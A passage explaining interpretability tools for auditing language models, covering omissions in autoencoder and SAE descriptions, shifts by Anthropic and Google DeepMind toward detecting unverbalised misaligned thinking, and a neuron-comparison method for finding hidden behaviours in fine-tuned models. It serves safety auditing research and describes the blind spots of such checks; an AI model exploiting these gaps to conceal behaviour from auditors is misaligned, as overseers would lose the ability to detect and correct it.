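The natural language autoencoder, like an SAE, is trained to reconstruct activations, so its descriptions may leave out variables that are rare or add little to the activation. These omissions would be even harder to measure than an SAE's because there is no list of latents to count.

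On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a broader change in its interpretability team's priorities. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and to trace the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less.

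The team has moved away from the goal that motivated much SAE research, but this doesn't show that SAEs fail in audits. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme still called SAEs a valuable tool when they introduced the turn-averaged version.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. It had already made basic SAE research a lower priority.

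Some auditors may not need a trained dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) work directly with the neurons in a model's MLP blocks. They compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The method has no dictionary that could leave out a rare concept. But the auditor must still work out what each neuron does, partly from automatic descriptions and the passages that activate it most, and needs a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared.
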